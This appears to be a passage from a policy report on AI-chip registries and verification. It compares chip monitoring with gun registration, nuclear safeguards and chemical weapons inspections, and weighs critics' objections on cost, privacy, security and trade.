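Federal law requires licensed businesses to put serial numbers on guns, but it generally doesn't require people to number guns they make for their own use. They can print plastic parts or buy a kit with a nearly finished frame and the tools to complete it. Sellers long treated the unfinished frames as ordinary parts, so they sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Homemade guns without serial numbers are often called ghost guns.

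In 2022 ATF extended its definition of a firearm to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun, and its definition of a frame or receiver to some unfinished ones. Manufacturers sued, and on March 26, 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7 to 2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The majority reasoned that people call an unfinished object a weapon if its purpose is obvious. It also noted that the law explicitly covers starter guns, and that some kits take no more work to complete than a starter gun takes to convert into a working gun. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the court decided only that the rule was valid for at least some kits, and left open whether the law covers every product that ATF might include.

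The case was about the wording of the 1968 act, not the constitutional right to bear arms. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the restrictions on kits violated that right because Americans had made guns at home since colonial times (Law360, *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*). The judge's order protects the company Defense Distributed and all current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026). If joining the group is enough to gain protection, the order could cover many more people than those who sued.

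Between 2017 and 2023, police recovered 92,702 privately made guns and submitted them for tracing, according to ATF data cited by Everytown (2026). Everytown puts this at 4 percent of traced crime guns, though it is closer to 3 percent of all crime guns submitted for tracing. ATF calls trafficking in these guns an emerging trend, so a seven-year average may understate their current share.

### Canada, New Zealand and Australia

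Canada had registered handguns since 1934, and in 1995 it passed a law extending registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns. The Justice Department told Parliament that the new program would cost C$119 million and bring in C$117 million in fees, leaving taxpayers to pay C$2 million. The Auditor General reported in 2002 that the department expected to spend more than C$1 billion by 2005. A second audit, in 2006, put the net cost up to March 2005 at C$946 million.

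That figure includes licensing about two million gun owners, so registration alone cost less. The department told the auditors that the program had first focused on high-risk owners but came to regulate everyone excessively, which made it complicated to run and hard to comply with. Most of the money was spent on setting up the program. In 2010 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police estimated that ending the registration of rifles and shotguns would save less than C$4 million a year.

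Owners eventually registered about 7 million rifles and shotguns. Nobody knew what share of Canadians' guns this was, because estimates of the total varied widely. The government repeatedly extended an amnesty for owners who had missed the deadline. Parliament abolished this part of the registry in 2012, and the government destroyed the records. Quebec sued to keep the records on its residents, lost in 2015, and later opened its own registry.

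New Zealand gave up its first registry of rifles and shotguns in 1983 because the police couldn't keep it accurate, and licensed the owners instead. After a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019, Parliament approved a new registry. It opened in June 2023, and owners had up to five years to enter their guns.

Australia's states and territories register guns in eight separate systems. In December 2023, their governments agreed to connect these in a national register, with a target of mid-2028. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, they promised to speed up the work. Separate national registries of AI chips would have the same weakness unless governments linked them, since a chip that crossed a border would leave one registry but might not appear in another.

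### What registration achieves

Some evidence suggests that registration makes it harder for criminals to get guns locally. In 2001 Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and Lisa Hepburn compared the origins of crime guns in 25 American cities. Where the state required both registration and a license to buy, about 34 percent of the guns came from dealers in the same state, compared with 84 percent where it required neither. The study can't separate the effect of registration from that of licensing. It also shows that many criminals got guns from other states, much as Chinese buyers got chips through countries with looser controls.

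Researchers disagree about whether Canada's gun laws reduced homicides. In 2012, Caillin Langmann found no significant link between the laws and the homicide rate from 1974 to 2008. In 2011, Étienne Blais and two colleagues had found that homicides fell after the 1995 law. That law required owners to register rifles and shotguns, but it also tightened licensing, so even if the law reduced homicides, registration may not have been the cause. Gun homicides rose for several years after Canada stopped requiring registration of most rifles and shotguns in 2012, but criminals mostly used handguns, which owners still had to register.

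Homicide rates are an indirect test of whether a chip registry would work, because such a registry is meant to reveal missing chips. It would be more useful to know how often registered guns disappeared without the authorities noticing, but these studies didn't measure that.

### International rules on marking and trade

Three main international agreements cover the marking, tracing or trade of guns:

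| Agreement | Legally binding | Marking and records | What governments report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Firearms Protocol, 2001 | Yes, for members | Mark guns when made and imported; keep records at least 10 years | No regular report on transfers, but members share information |
| International Tracing Instrument, 2005 | No | Mark guns; keep production records at least 30 years and others at least 20 | How they are carrying out the rules, every two years |
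| Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014 | Yes, for members | No marking rule; keep export records at least 10 years | Their control system, once; exports and imports of weapons, every year |

None of these agreements creates a worldwide list of guns. A government that recovers a foreign gun asks the country that made or last imported it to check its records. Agencies in 52 countries also send requests through ATF's online system. The annual reports under the Arms Trade Treaty give totals for types of weapon, not serial numbers, and governments may leave out commercially sensitive or secret information. Some governments file late or not at all, and others keep their reports private.

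China has joined both binding agreements, but the United States has joined neither. It signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but President Trump announced in 2019 that the country would not join. The agreements suggest that many governments will accept common rules on marking chips and keeping records of them, even if a global registry is not achievable. The United States might likewise refuse to join an agreement on chips, although it already exchanges information on guns without belonging to these treaties.

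### How chips differ from guns

The United States had 21,367 licensed gun manufacturers in 2025. Between 2017 and 2020, about 14 percent of such manufacturers, or some 2,000 companies, made 99 percent of the guns. By contrast, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Chips are therefore much easier than guns to monitor where they are made, and each one can be registered before it is sold.

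Chips are also easier to monitor than guns because a registry of new chips could cover most computing power within a few years. A registry of new guns would take generations to cover most of the guns in use, since American dealers sold at least 235 million guns between 2003 and 2022 and guns remain dangerous for decades. In fiscal year 2024, 6 percent of successful gun traces needed records more than 30 years old.

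The high price of chips makes a registry easier to afford. Canada's C$946 million program cost about C$135 (roughly US$100) for each of 7 million guns, a large addition to the price of a cheap rifle. The same amount would add only 0.25% to the price of a $40,000 B300. Owners of such expensive chips also have their own reasons to keep count of them. But the high price also makes smuggling more tempting, since a server with eight B300s contains $320,000 worth of chips.

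Guns and chips differ most in whether people can make them at home. A hobbyist can complete an unnumbered gun with a kit, but making an advanced AI chip requires a fab. Unregistered chips would have to come from a government with its own chip industry, such as China's, or from theft and false records at a known plant. Chips are also harder to disguise. Criminals file the serial numbers off guns, and ATF has a forensic program to recover them, but an electronic check can confirm a chip's identity.

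Ghost-gun sellers avoided the rules for years by selling frames that were almost finished. A chip registry that covered only finished chips would leave a similar gap for bare dies. Lawmakers could avoid years of litigation over the definition of a chip by naming dies and partly assembled packages in the law.

Finally, the US Constitution protects the right to bear arms but not a right to own AI chips. Chip companies could still challenge inspections as unreasonable searches, or argue that an agency had exceeded its powers, as the gun manufacturers did in *VanDerStok*. But they would have fewer legal grounds than gun owners, so chips should be easier to regulate in the United States. Political opposition can also defeat a registry. Canadians have no constitutional right to own guns, but their registry was abolished because of opposition from gun owners, who were numerous and could vote. Far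 fewer people own AI chips, so opposition to a chip registry would come mainly from companies.

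## Controls on nuclear material and chemicals

Foreign inspectors visit nuclear and chemical plants, whereas the international agreements on guns leave each government to police its own factories and dealers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. People who want an international body to monitor AI chips usually have one of these two organizations in mind.

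### How much material makes a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. The other main bomb material is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. It also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect that this much is missing.

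| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals are shorter for material closer to being usable in a bomb. The quantities are partly a convention. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and some physicists think a skilled designer would need much less.

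Governments declare their nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it, then report every change in stock. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare these records with a physical count, weigh items, and send samples to the agency's laboratories. Chip inspectors would likewise compare a registry with a physical count.

Nuclear material is easy to account for when it comes as numbered objects, such as the fuel assemblies in a reactor, but much harder when it is a liquid or powder, because some sticks in pipes or ends up in waste. In 2003 the Japanese government announced that its Tokai plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium from used fuel than expected since 1977. That was about 3 percent of the total, and enough for 25 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The government later recalculated the shortfall as 59 kilograms, and nobody found evidence of theft.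 Chips in a data center can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies. A fab is more like Tokai because its yield is uncertain, although inspectors at a fab could count every die.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. The IAEA's traditional seal is a metal cap with random scratches inside. Inspectors photograph the scratches before they attach the seal and compare them when they take it back, so a copy would not match. Cameras record any movement of the material between visits. Some equipment now sends its data out of the plant, and *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) reports that the agency approved routine remote transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

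### Where the inspectors go

The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied its controls, called safeguards, in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, which is 39 percent of the agency's operating budget and about €130,000 for each of those sites. Member governments refused to raise the total budget even in line with inflation, although the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing.

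The agency's analysts work out the routes by which a country could obtain weapons material and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near-term if it would take up to two years, medium-term if two to five, and long-term if more than five. The agency checks faster routes and more sensitive materials more often and more thoroughly.

Most governments have agreed to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all their nuclear material. But the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, including the United States and China, choose which facilities to offer for safeguards, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about material in the facilities it selects from those. A chip agreement on this model would be weakest in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

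Countries with little or no nuclear material got an exemption in 1974. It suspended their duty to give the agency an initial report on all their material and the agency's right to carry out checks there. The agency's board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each country had to accept the change. Thirteen countries still had the old terms in June 2025, and Saudi Arabia had given them up only the year before. A chip treaty that excused countries with few chips could have the same problem once those countries started building data centers.

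### Iraq's hidden program, and Iran's missing uranium

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear center at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material essentially in order. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Iraq's declarations had been accurate about the material they covered but had omitted this program.

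The agency responded by making more use of intelligence and of swabs that pick up traces of nuclear material. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, under which governments also declare uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Joining is voluntary, and 47 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had not brought a protocol into force by June 2025.

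Even with an Additional Protocol in force, it is hard to show that a country has no secret nuclear program. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded for 75 countries that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61 with a protocol in force, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. A chip registry would have the same limitation. The equivalent of the Additional Protocol would be tracking chipmaking machines and letting inspectors look for undeclared data centers, both of which the draft superintelligence treaty includes.

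Inspectors also need continued access. They left Iran after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. According to IAEA (2026), they had still not returned to the damaged sites almost a year later, and the agency had lost track of the material there. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* reports that the agency told its members it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

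The unverified stock includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). At the 60 percent enrichment that Iran had reached, this is about ten significant quantities. IAEA (2025) had reminded Iran that the agency's goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Without the inspectors' earlier records, nobody would know how much uranium to look for, but those records can't show where it is now.

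### Which chemicals the OPCW watches

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it makes no exception for great powers. All members had to destroy their chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023.

Industry needs many chemicals that can also serve as weapons or ingredients for them. The convention sorts them into three lists, or schedules, and also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals:

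| Group | Example | Plants declare above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with hardly any peaceful use | Sarin | 100 grams | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and for mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
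| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medicine and research on protection against chemical weapons. Each year, companies send declarations to their own government, which passes them to the OPCW.

Inspectors give two days' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 plant. They compare the records with the equipment and check that the plant isn't making any Schedule 1 chemicals. To protect its trade secrets, a company can cover up equipment or withhold papers unrelated to the inspection, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way. Chip designers would want similar protection for their trade secrets.

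Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. Roughly 5,000 plants were subject to inspection, so it inspected about one in twenty each year, while the IAEA averaged more than two checks per site. The OPCW's inspections are better at confirming that declarations are broadly honest than at detecting small diversions.

Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. A demand would amount to a public accusation, and finding nothing would embarrass the country that made it.

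### Weapons that the declarations left out

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration, and in 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The members responded in 2018 by giving the OPCW the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. But inspectors could not search freely until the government fell in December 2024. The OPCW then said there might be more than 100 relevant sites, though Syria had declared fewer than 30.

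The schedules also had a gap. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet chemists had developed these agents decades earlier, and one of the chemists had revealed the program in 1992, but the schedules didn't list them. The convention bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but plants had to declare only the listed ones. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first time they had extended the schedules.

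Britain blamed Russia for the poisoning, and Russia denied responsibility. If Britain was right, Russia had kept a secret supply even though the OPCW had confirmed six months earlier that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared.

### Why chips might be easier to watch

The draft treaty's inspection body is modeled on the IAEA. The treaty's supporters think chips suit this kind of control because few factories make them and large data centers are hard to hide. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make all the logic dies for AI chips, and notes that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home.

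Production of advanced chips should be easier to control than uranium enrichment. Uranium ore is common, and a plant that enriches enough for a bomb each year can fit in an ordinary warehouse and use little power. Nobody can yet make the most advanced chips without ASML's lithography machines. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager doubt that great powers would accept verified limits on AI, but they think its physical infrastructure may be easier to regulate than that of nuclear weapons.

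This advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues warn that bottlenecks in the supply chain could loosen if governments wait.

### No number of chips equals one bomb

The IAEA can define a "significant quantity" of nuclear material because an explosion requires a minimum amount. No such minimum exists for AI chips, since 16 H100s can train the same model as 16,000 if they have enough memory and a thousand times as long. The draft treaty bases its 16-chip limit on a limit on training, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

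Besides quantities, the IAEA considers how long a country would need to make a weapon, and inspectors could ask a similar question about chips. Under the treaty's assumptions, about 390 H100s would take a month to reach the banned amount of training. A monthly count could therefore catch the loss of a few hundred chips in time, but 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about a day. Moving and reconnecting that many would take longer than the training, which gives inspectors some extra time, but large data centers would still need constant monitoring.

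Chips and training methods also improve every year, so a chip regulator might have to cut its limits by two-thirds in a single year. The IAEA has never had to do this with its significant quantities, because the properties of uranium-235 don't change.

Another objection is that the civilian industry is too large. Scher concedes that the market for the banned ozone-depleting refrigerants was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares the size of a market with a company's stock market value. The chemical industry is a better comparison. It has operated under international inspections since 1997 and sells several trillion dollars' worth of goods a year, far more than the roughly $240 billion that Nvidia's expected 2026 output would be worth at B300 prices.

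Size alone is therefore not an obstacle. But the most dangerous AI chips are also the ones customers most want, which makes them harder to restrict than sarin or bomb-grade uranium. Sarin has almost no legitimate market, and power companies don't need bomb-grade uranium, so strict limits on them cost industry little.

### Software and the "category error"

A finished AI model is a file, so someone can copy it without anything going missing from an inventory. Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of this problem, since bomb designs can spread too. But a country that steals a design still has to obtain the uranium, which is the hard part. A country that steals a model skips most of the hard work, and inspectors might not notice the few chips needed to run it.

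Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a broader objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy published in July. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model, they argue, can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Anthropic's Claude model largely wrote the section containing this argument.

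They are right that a chip count can't distinguish a legal brief from a phishing campaign, so counting chips couldn't enforce a ban on phishing. But the draft treaty limits how much computing goes into training, which does depend on the number of chips. Chemical plants can also change use, and OPCW inspectors visit them because the same equipment can make pesticides or ingredients for nerve agents. However, chemicals leave residues that inspectors can test for, while the techniques for checking past computations, on which Plan A depends, are still unproven.

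Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time, models and engineers are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they want the United States to deny China access to advanced chips, including "the chips already in the wild", which would require knowing where those chips are. They disagree with the treaty's supporters mainly over trust. They expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, as they say the Soviet Union did with arms control, while the United States obeys it. Export controls don't depend on China's honesty, but Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that smugglers and cloud customers get around them and that control of the supply chain may fade over five to ten years.

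They also see a warning in Atoms for Peace. President Eisenhower proposed the program in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, and it led to the IAEA. Some of the technology and training ended up in weapons programs. The draft treaty would similarly make it easier for China to buy foreign chips in exchange for inspections.

### Whether great powers give up weapons they want

Emery-Xu and colleagues listed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Great powers did ban biological weapons in 1972, but they had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. British analysts thought at the time that biological weapons would add almost nothing to deterrence. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it. The United States and the Soviet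 Union also agreed that year to limit missile defenses, which worked poorly at the time. The United States withdrew from that agreement when the technology began to look viable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that the United States and China will admit foreign inspectors to privately owned plants. But both countries had nuclear weapons to fall back on when they gave up chemical ones, and advanced AI has no obvious substitute.

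This objection is serious, but it rests on a small sample. There have been few great powers and few technologies of this importance, and in hindsight one can often name something as a substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a condition under which rivals can agree. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead was worth little, and they could negotiate limits. No one knows whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If each improvement keeps bringing a large military advantage, rivals will still be tempted to cheat.

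They add that inspectors must be able to detect cheating early enough for governments to stop it before it changes the balance of power. Simple rules, such as a ban on all training above a certain size, help because inspectors don't have to argue about which uses are acceptable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1946 report by an American government committee, which concluded that inspections alone could never make nuclear rivals secure. The committee proposed putting the dangerous work under an international body instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments should consider such a monopoly for AI, but they also think it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

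The treaty's supporters reply that superintelligence is a different kind of weapon. Scher argues that a nuclear bomb gives its owner an advantage, while an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its makers too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI development "a race to suicide" and says that no leader who understood this would want to win. If they are right, no substitute is needed, because there is no advantage to replace.

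The reply depends on what leaders believe. The same page concedes that a government might take the risk if it expected a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It suggests that other powers should then threaten force and use it if necessary, citing the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. That strike may have delayed Iran's program, but it also helped end inspections at the damaged sites, and a year later the IAEA could no longer say where the uranium was.

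## What critics say chip monitoring would cost

Critics say that monitoring AI chips would be expensive, expose private data, create security holes, drive customers to Chinese suppliers and give governments too much power. Some of these objections concern registering chips and checking where they are, as the Chip Security Act would do. Others concern controlling what the chips compute, which under Plan A would involve taps on data-center cables, remote off-switches, a ceiling on AI capability and a ban on new models that anyone can download. The two sides are often discussing different measures, since defenders describe the paperwork for a registry while critics are thinking of the taps and switches.

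### Compliance costs and chip prices

In his defense of Plan A, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten guessed that its rules would raise the price of AI chips by "a few percent". He expects falling prices to outweigh this, since the price of a given amount of computing power drops by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 3 percent increase in about a month, but buyers would still pay more than without the rules. Nvidia's expected 2026 output is worth about $240 billion at B300 prices. Three percent of that is about $7 billion a year, more than thirty times what the IAEA budgets for nuclear verification.

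Alexander also guessed how far the chip industry would move up a ranking of American industries by regulatory burden. An industry at the 95th percentile has heavier rules than 95 percent of the others. In a footnote he gave three other guesses:

| Source | Burden now | Burden under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's published figure | About 50th percentile | About 95th |
| Alexander's own estimate | 40th | 75th |
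| A chip expert he consulted | 20th | 95th |
| The AI model Claude Fable | 60th | 97th |

None of these numbers is based on a study. The guesses differ even on how heavily the government regulates the industry today, which somebody could measure. Anthropic, which makes Fable, is one of the companies Plan A would regulate. A percentile can't be converted into dollars, so the table doesn't support the "few percent" figure.

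Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, report that the first installations of equipment to check how chips are used would cost less than $10 billion in total. The equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data center. These figures come from Plan A's supporters and cover equipment that engineers haven't finished designing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the equipment's cost and its effect on operations among the questions that still need research.

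Checking where exported chips are should be much cheaper, judging by the $12 million CBO expects BIS to spend. Any such forecast deserves caution, though, because Canada's gun program cost taxpayers hundreds of times the promised amount.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that honest American companies would bear most of the burden. They would have to install unproven tracking systems, interpret ambiguous rules and report false alarms, while smugglers kept operating through shell companies. Hoefer gives no figures. The complaint is partly right, since honest pharmacies and gun dealers also do most of the paperwork under drug and gun rules. But an honest data center's chips can answer a ping automatically, so most of its expense would come from false alarms. A trial in a few countries could measure how many there would be.

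Slowing AI down would cost far more than any of this. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the plan would "dramatically cut" AI companies' profits in the short run, because they would have to develop AI more slowly and publish their research. Alexander's figure of a few percent doesn't include this lost profit. The response says the plan would not be a net loss, because an unrestrained race would probably end with everyone dead and profits at zero.

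Whether the slowdown is worthwhile therefore depends on whether superintelligence is coming soon. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, wants people to take the plan seriously but says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the two camps that he didn't know which was right and suggested they agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, because people have crossed earlier red lines with little thought. A registry could start before this dispute is settled, because it costs little and would help against smuggling even if superintelligence never came.

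### The "global panopticon"

Alexander says one of the most common objections to Plan A compared it to a panopticon, a prison whose guards can watch every cell. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals "a recipe" for it.

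Alexander replies that the rules bind companies, so the government would audit factories and data centers, not search private homes. He adds that Americans already put up with much closer surveillance. Banks, for example, know which shops their customers buy from. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had earlier debated whether to report his ChatGPT conversations to the police.

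He also points to BIS's January 2026 rule, which requires customer screening and laboratory tests, and says that none of Plan A's critics seem to have called that rule dystopian. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the rule sets conditions for companies that choose to sell certain chips to China, while Plan A would cover nearly every AI data center in the United States and China.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a better case against the plan. Like Alexander, it starts from the fact that the rules apply to data centers, but it points out that data centers handle everyone's conversations. Plan A's optical taps would let governments read whatever passes through them. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, as Plan A predicts, a government with access to the data centers could watch all of that.

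Plan A provides for "zero data retention", meaning that an AI company doesn't store what its users type. But according to the essay, the plan would cap the computing power covered by this promise at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about half a percent of what companies had sold by the end of 2025. A weaker, probabilistic promise could cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would run with no such promise. If AI grew to those limits, only about a thousandth of it would have either protection. The plan has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to stop a government from dropping the privacy rule.

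The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much wider use of zero data retention. It also argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that the US government can already see what happens in a data center if it wants to, and that taps would let the public and other governments see it too.

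This answer leaves out an important difference: a government that demands records from a company may face a refusal or a lawsuit, but it can read from an installed tap without asking. Making a model's training code public also doesn't help users if officials can see their conversations. The devices that compare fingerprints might limit the problem, but they are not ready. A registry of serial numbers and owners doesn't raise the problem, and neither does a location check.

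### When home computers catch up

By Alexander's figure, the price of computing power falls 30 percent a year. He reassures readers that no computer cheaper than $40,000 contains an H100, because the chip alone costs that much. At his rate, the same computing power would cost about $6,700 after five years and $1,100 after ten. Hobbyists already buy old server parts to use at home. A limit fixed at today's performance would therefore affect ordinary enthusiasts during the 2030s. After ten years, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would apply to equipment worth less than $20,000.

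Regulators could avoid this by raising the limit as chips improved. That would suit Plan A but not the draft treaty, whose limit would have to fall as training methods improved.

Plan A proposes tradable permits or redesigned chips if home hardware becomes much more common, and Alexander says that owners would at most pay a tax. Redesign would be difficult because a chip that can't do the arithmetic for AI will also struggle with graphics. Manufacturers could leave out the fast links and large memory that big training runs need, which most owners would never notice. They could also add software that detects and blocks AI training, but manufacturers would then decide what people may run on their own machines. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 by slowing down cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, and miners found ways around the limit in little more than a year.

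*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* objects more broadly that a state that demands detailed knowledge of something will "inevitably" go on to demand control of it. American machine guns fit this pattern. Owners had to register them from 1934, and in 1986 Congress banned civilians from owning newly made ones. But Canada abolished its registry of rifles and shotguns and destroyed the records, and the DEA had detailed figures on painkiller shipments for years and did too little with them. Control is therefore not inevitable, though a registry does make later restrictions easier to enforce, and some supporters of chip registries want them for that reason. The essay still concludes that limits on hardware are by far the most feasible way to restrict AI without overriding individual rights.

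### Security holes

Hoefer calls any tracking system "an immediate cybersecurity vulnerability". Attackers could fake a chip's location or manipulate the tracking features, and the records would show where sensitive sites are.

The claim about faking locations is mostly wrong for pings, because relaying a signal through another computer can't make a distant chip look near. Chips also don't need the beacons and GPS parts that Hoefer worries about. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes how a start-up located an H100 to within 500 kilometers by having it exchange signals with Google data centers, using only products already on the market.

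The worry that a chip registry would become a map of data centers is more reasonable. Satellite images already show the largest ones, but a list that included smaller ones, with their owners and numbers of chips, would be useful to spies and saboteurs. The registry's operator could reduce the risk by storing less detail. A record that a chip is in Malaysia is enough to show that it isn't in China, and only an inspector needs the address.

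Off-switches are much more dangerous than location checks. Someone who stole the key for a location check could make some chips report false locations, but someone who stole the key that authorizes chips to run, or found a flaw in the switch, might stop thousands of chips at once, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. A long enough accidental outage at the licensing office would also stop chips that need regular licenses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that built-in controls may have to resist attacks by governments, and that more research is needed on how to do this without leaking the owners' secrets.

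A government could also misuse an off-switch that worked perfectly. Plan A's off-switches are supposed to deter cheating the way nuclear weapons deter attack. In a discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because both sides know that radar shows whether the other has launched its missiles. There is no equivalent of radar for dangerous AI. The warning would come from experts who disagree with one another, so each government would suspect that the other might use the switch for some unrelated reason.

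### Foreign buyers and Chinese suppliers

Foreign customers may not want chips that report their location to the US government. Kellerman calls location tracking combined with remote shutdown "an enormous transfer of power" to the United States. He recalls the rumor that the American military could disable F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. The jets have no such switch, but they depend on American maintenance, software updates and intelligence, which Washington could withhold. Buyers of chips with a real off-switch would have good reason to fear that the United States could disable them.

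China has already used the issue against Nvidia. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed sales of the H20 to resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained backdoors, or hidden means of access. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and China went on to discourage purchases of the H20. Even a proposed tracking law can therefore give a foreign government an argument against American chips. But the episode is poor evidence of how many sales American chipmakers would lose because of tracking, since Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and might have discouraged H20 purchases anyway.

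For now, few buyers elsewhere have a good alternative. Huawei's 2026 output is expected to have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and Chinese customers want most of it. According to Kellerman, the European Union has committed €43 billion to doubling its share of world chip manufacturing to 20 percent by 2030, but is on course for only 11.7 percent. The risk of lost sales will grow if Huawei produces more. Nvidia has more to lose than anyone, yet it plans to make its own tracking software compulsory for many foreign customers. It announced the plan under pressure, days before a Senate hearing, but evidently thought its customers would stay.

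Even friendly governments may object. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, report that a French government commission complained that President Biden's order on AI reinforced American dominance by slowing development elsewhere. They expect countries building AI industries, such as Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Singapore, to hesitate before joining a US-led system.

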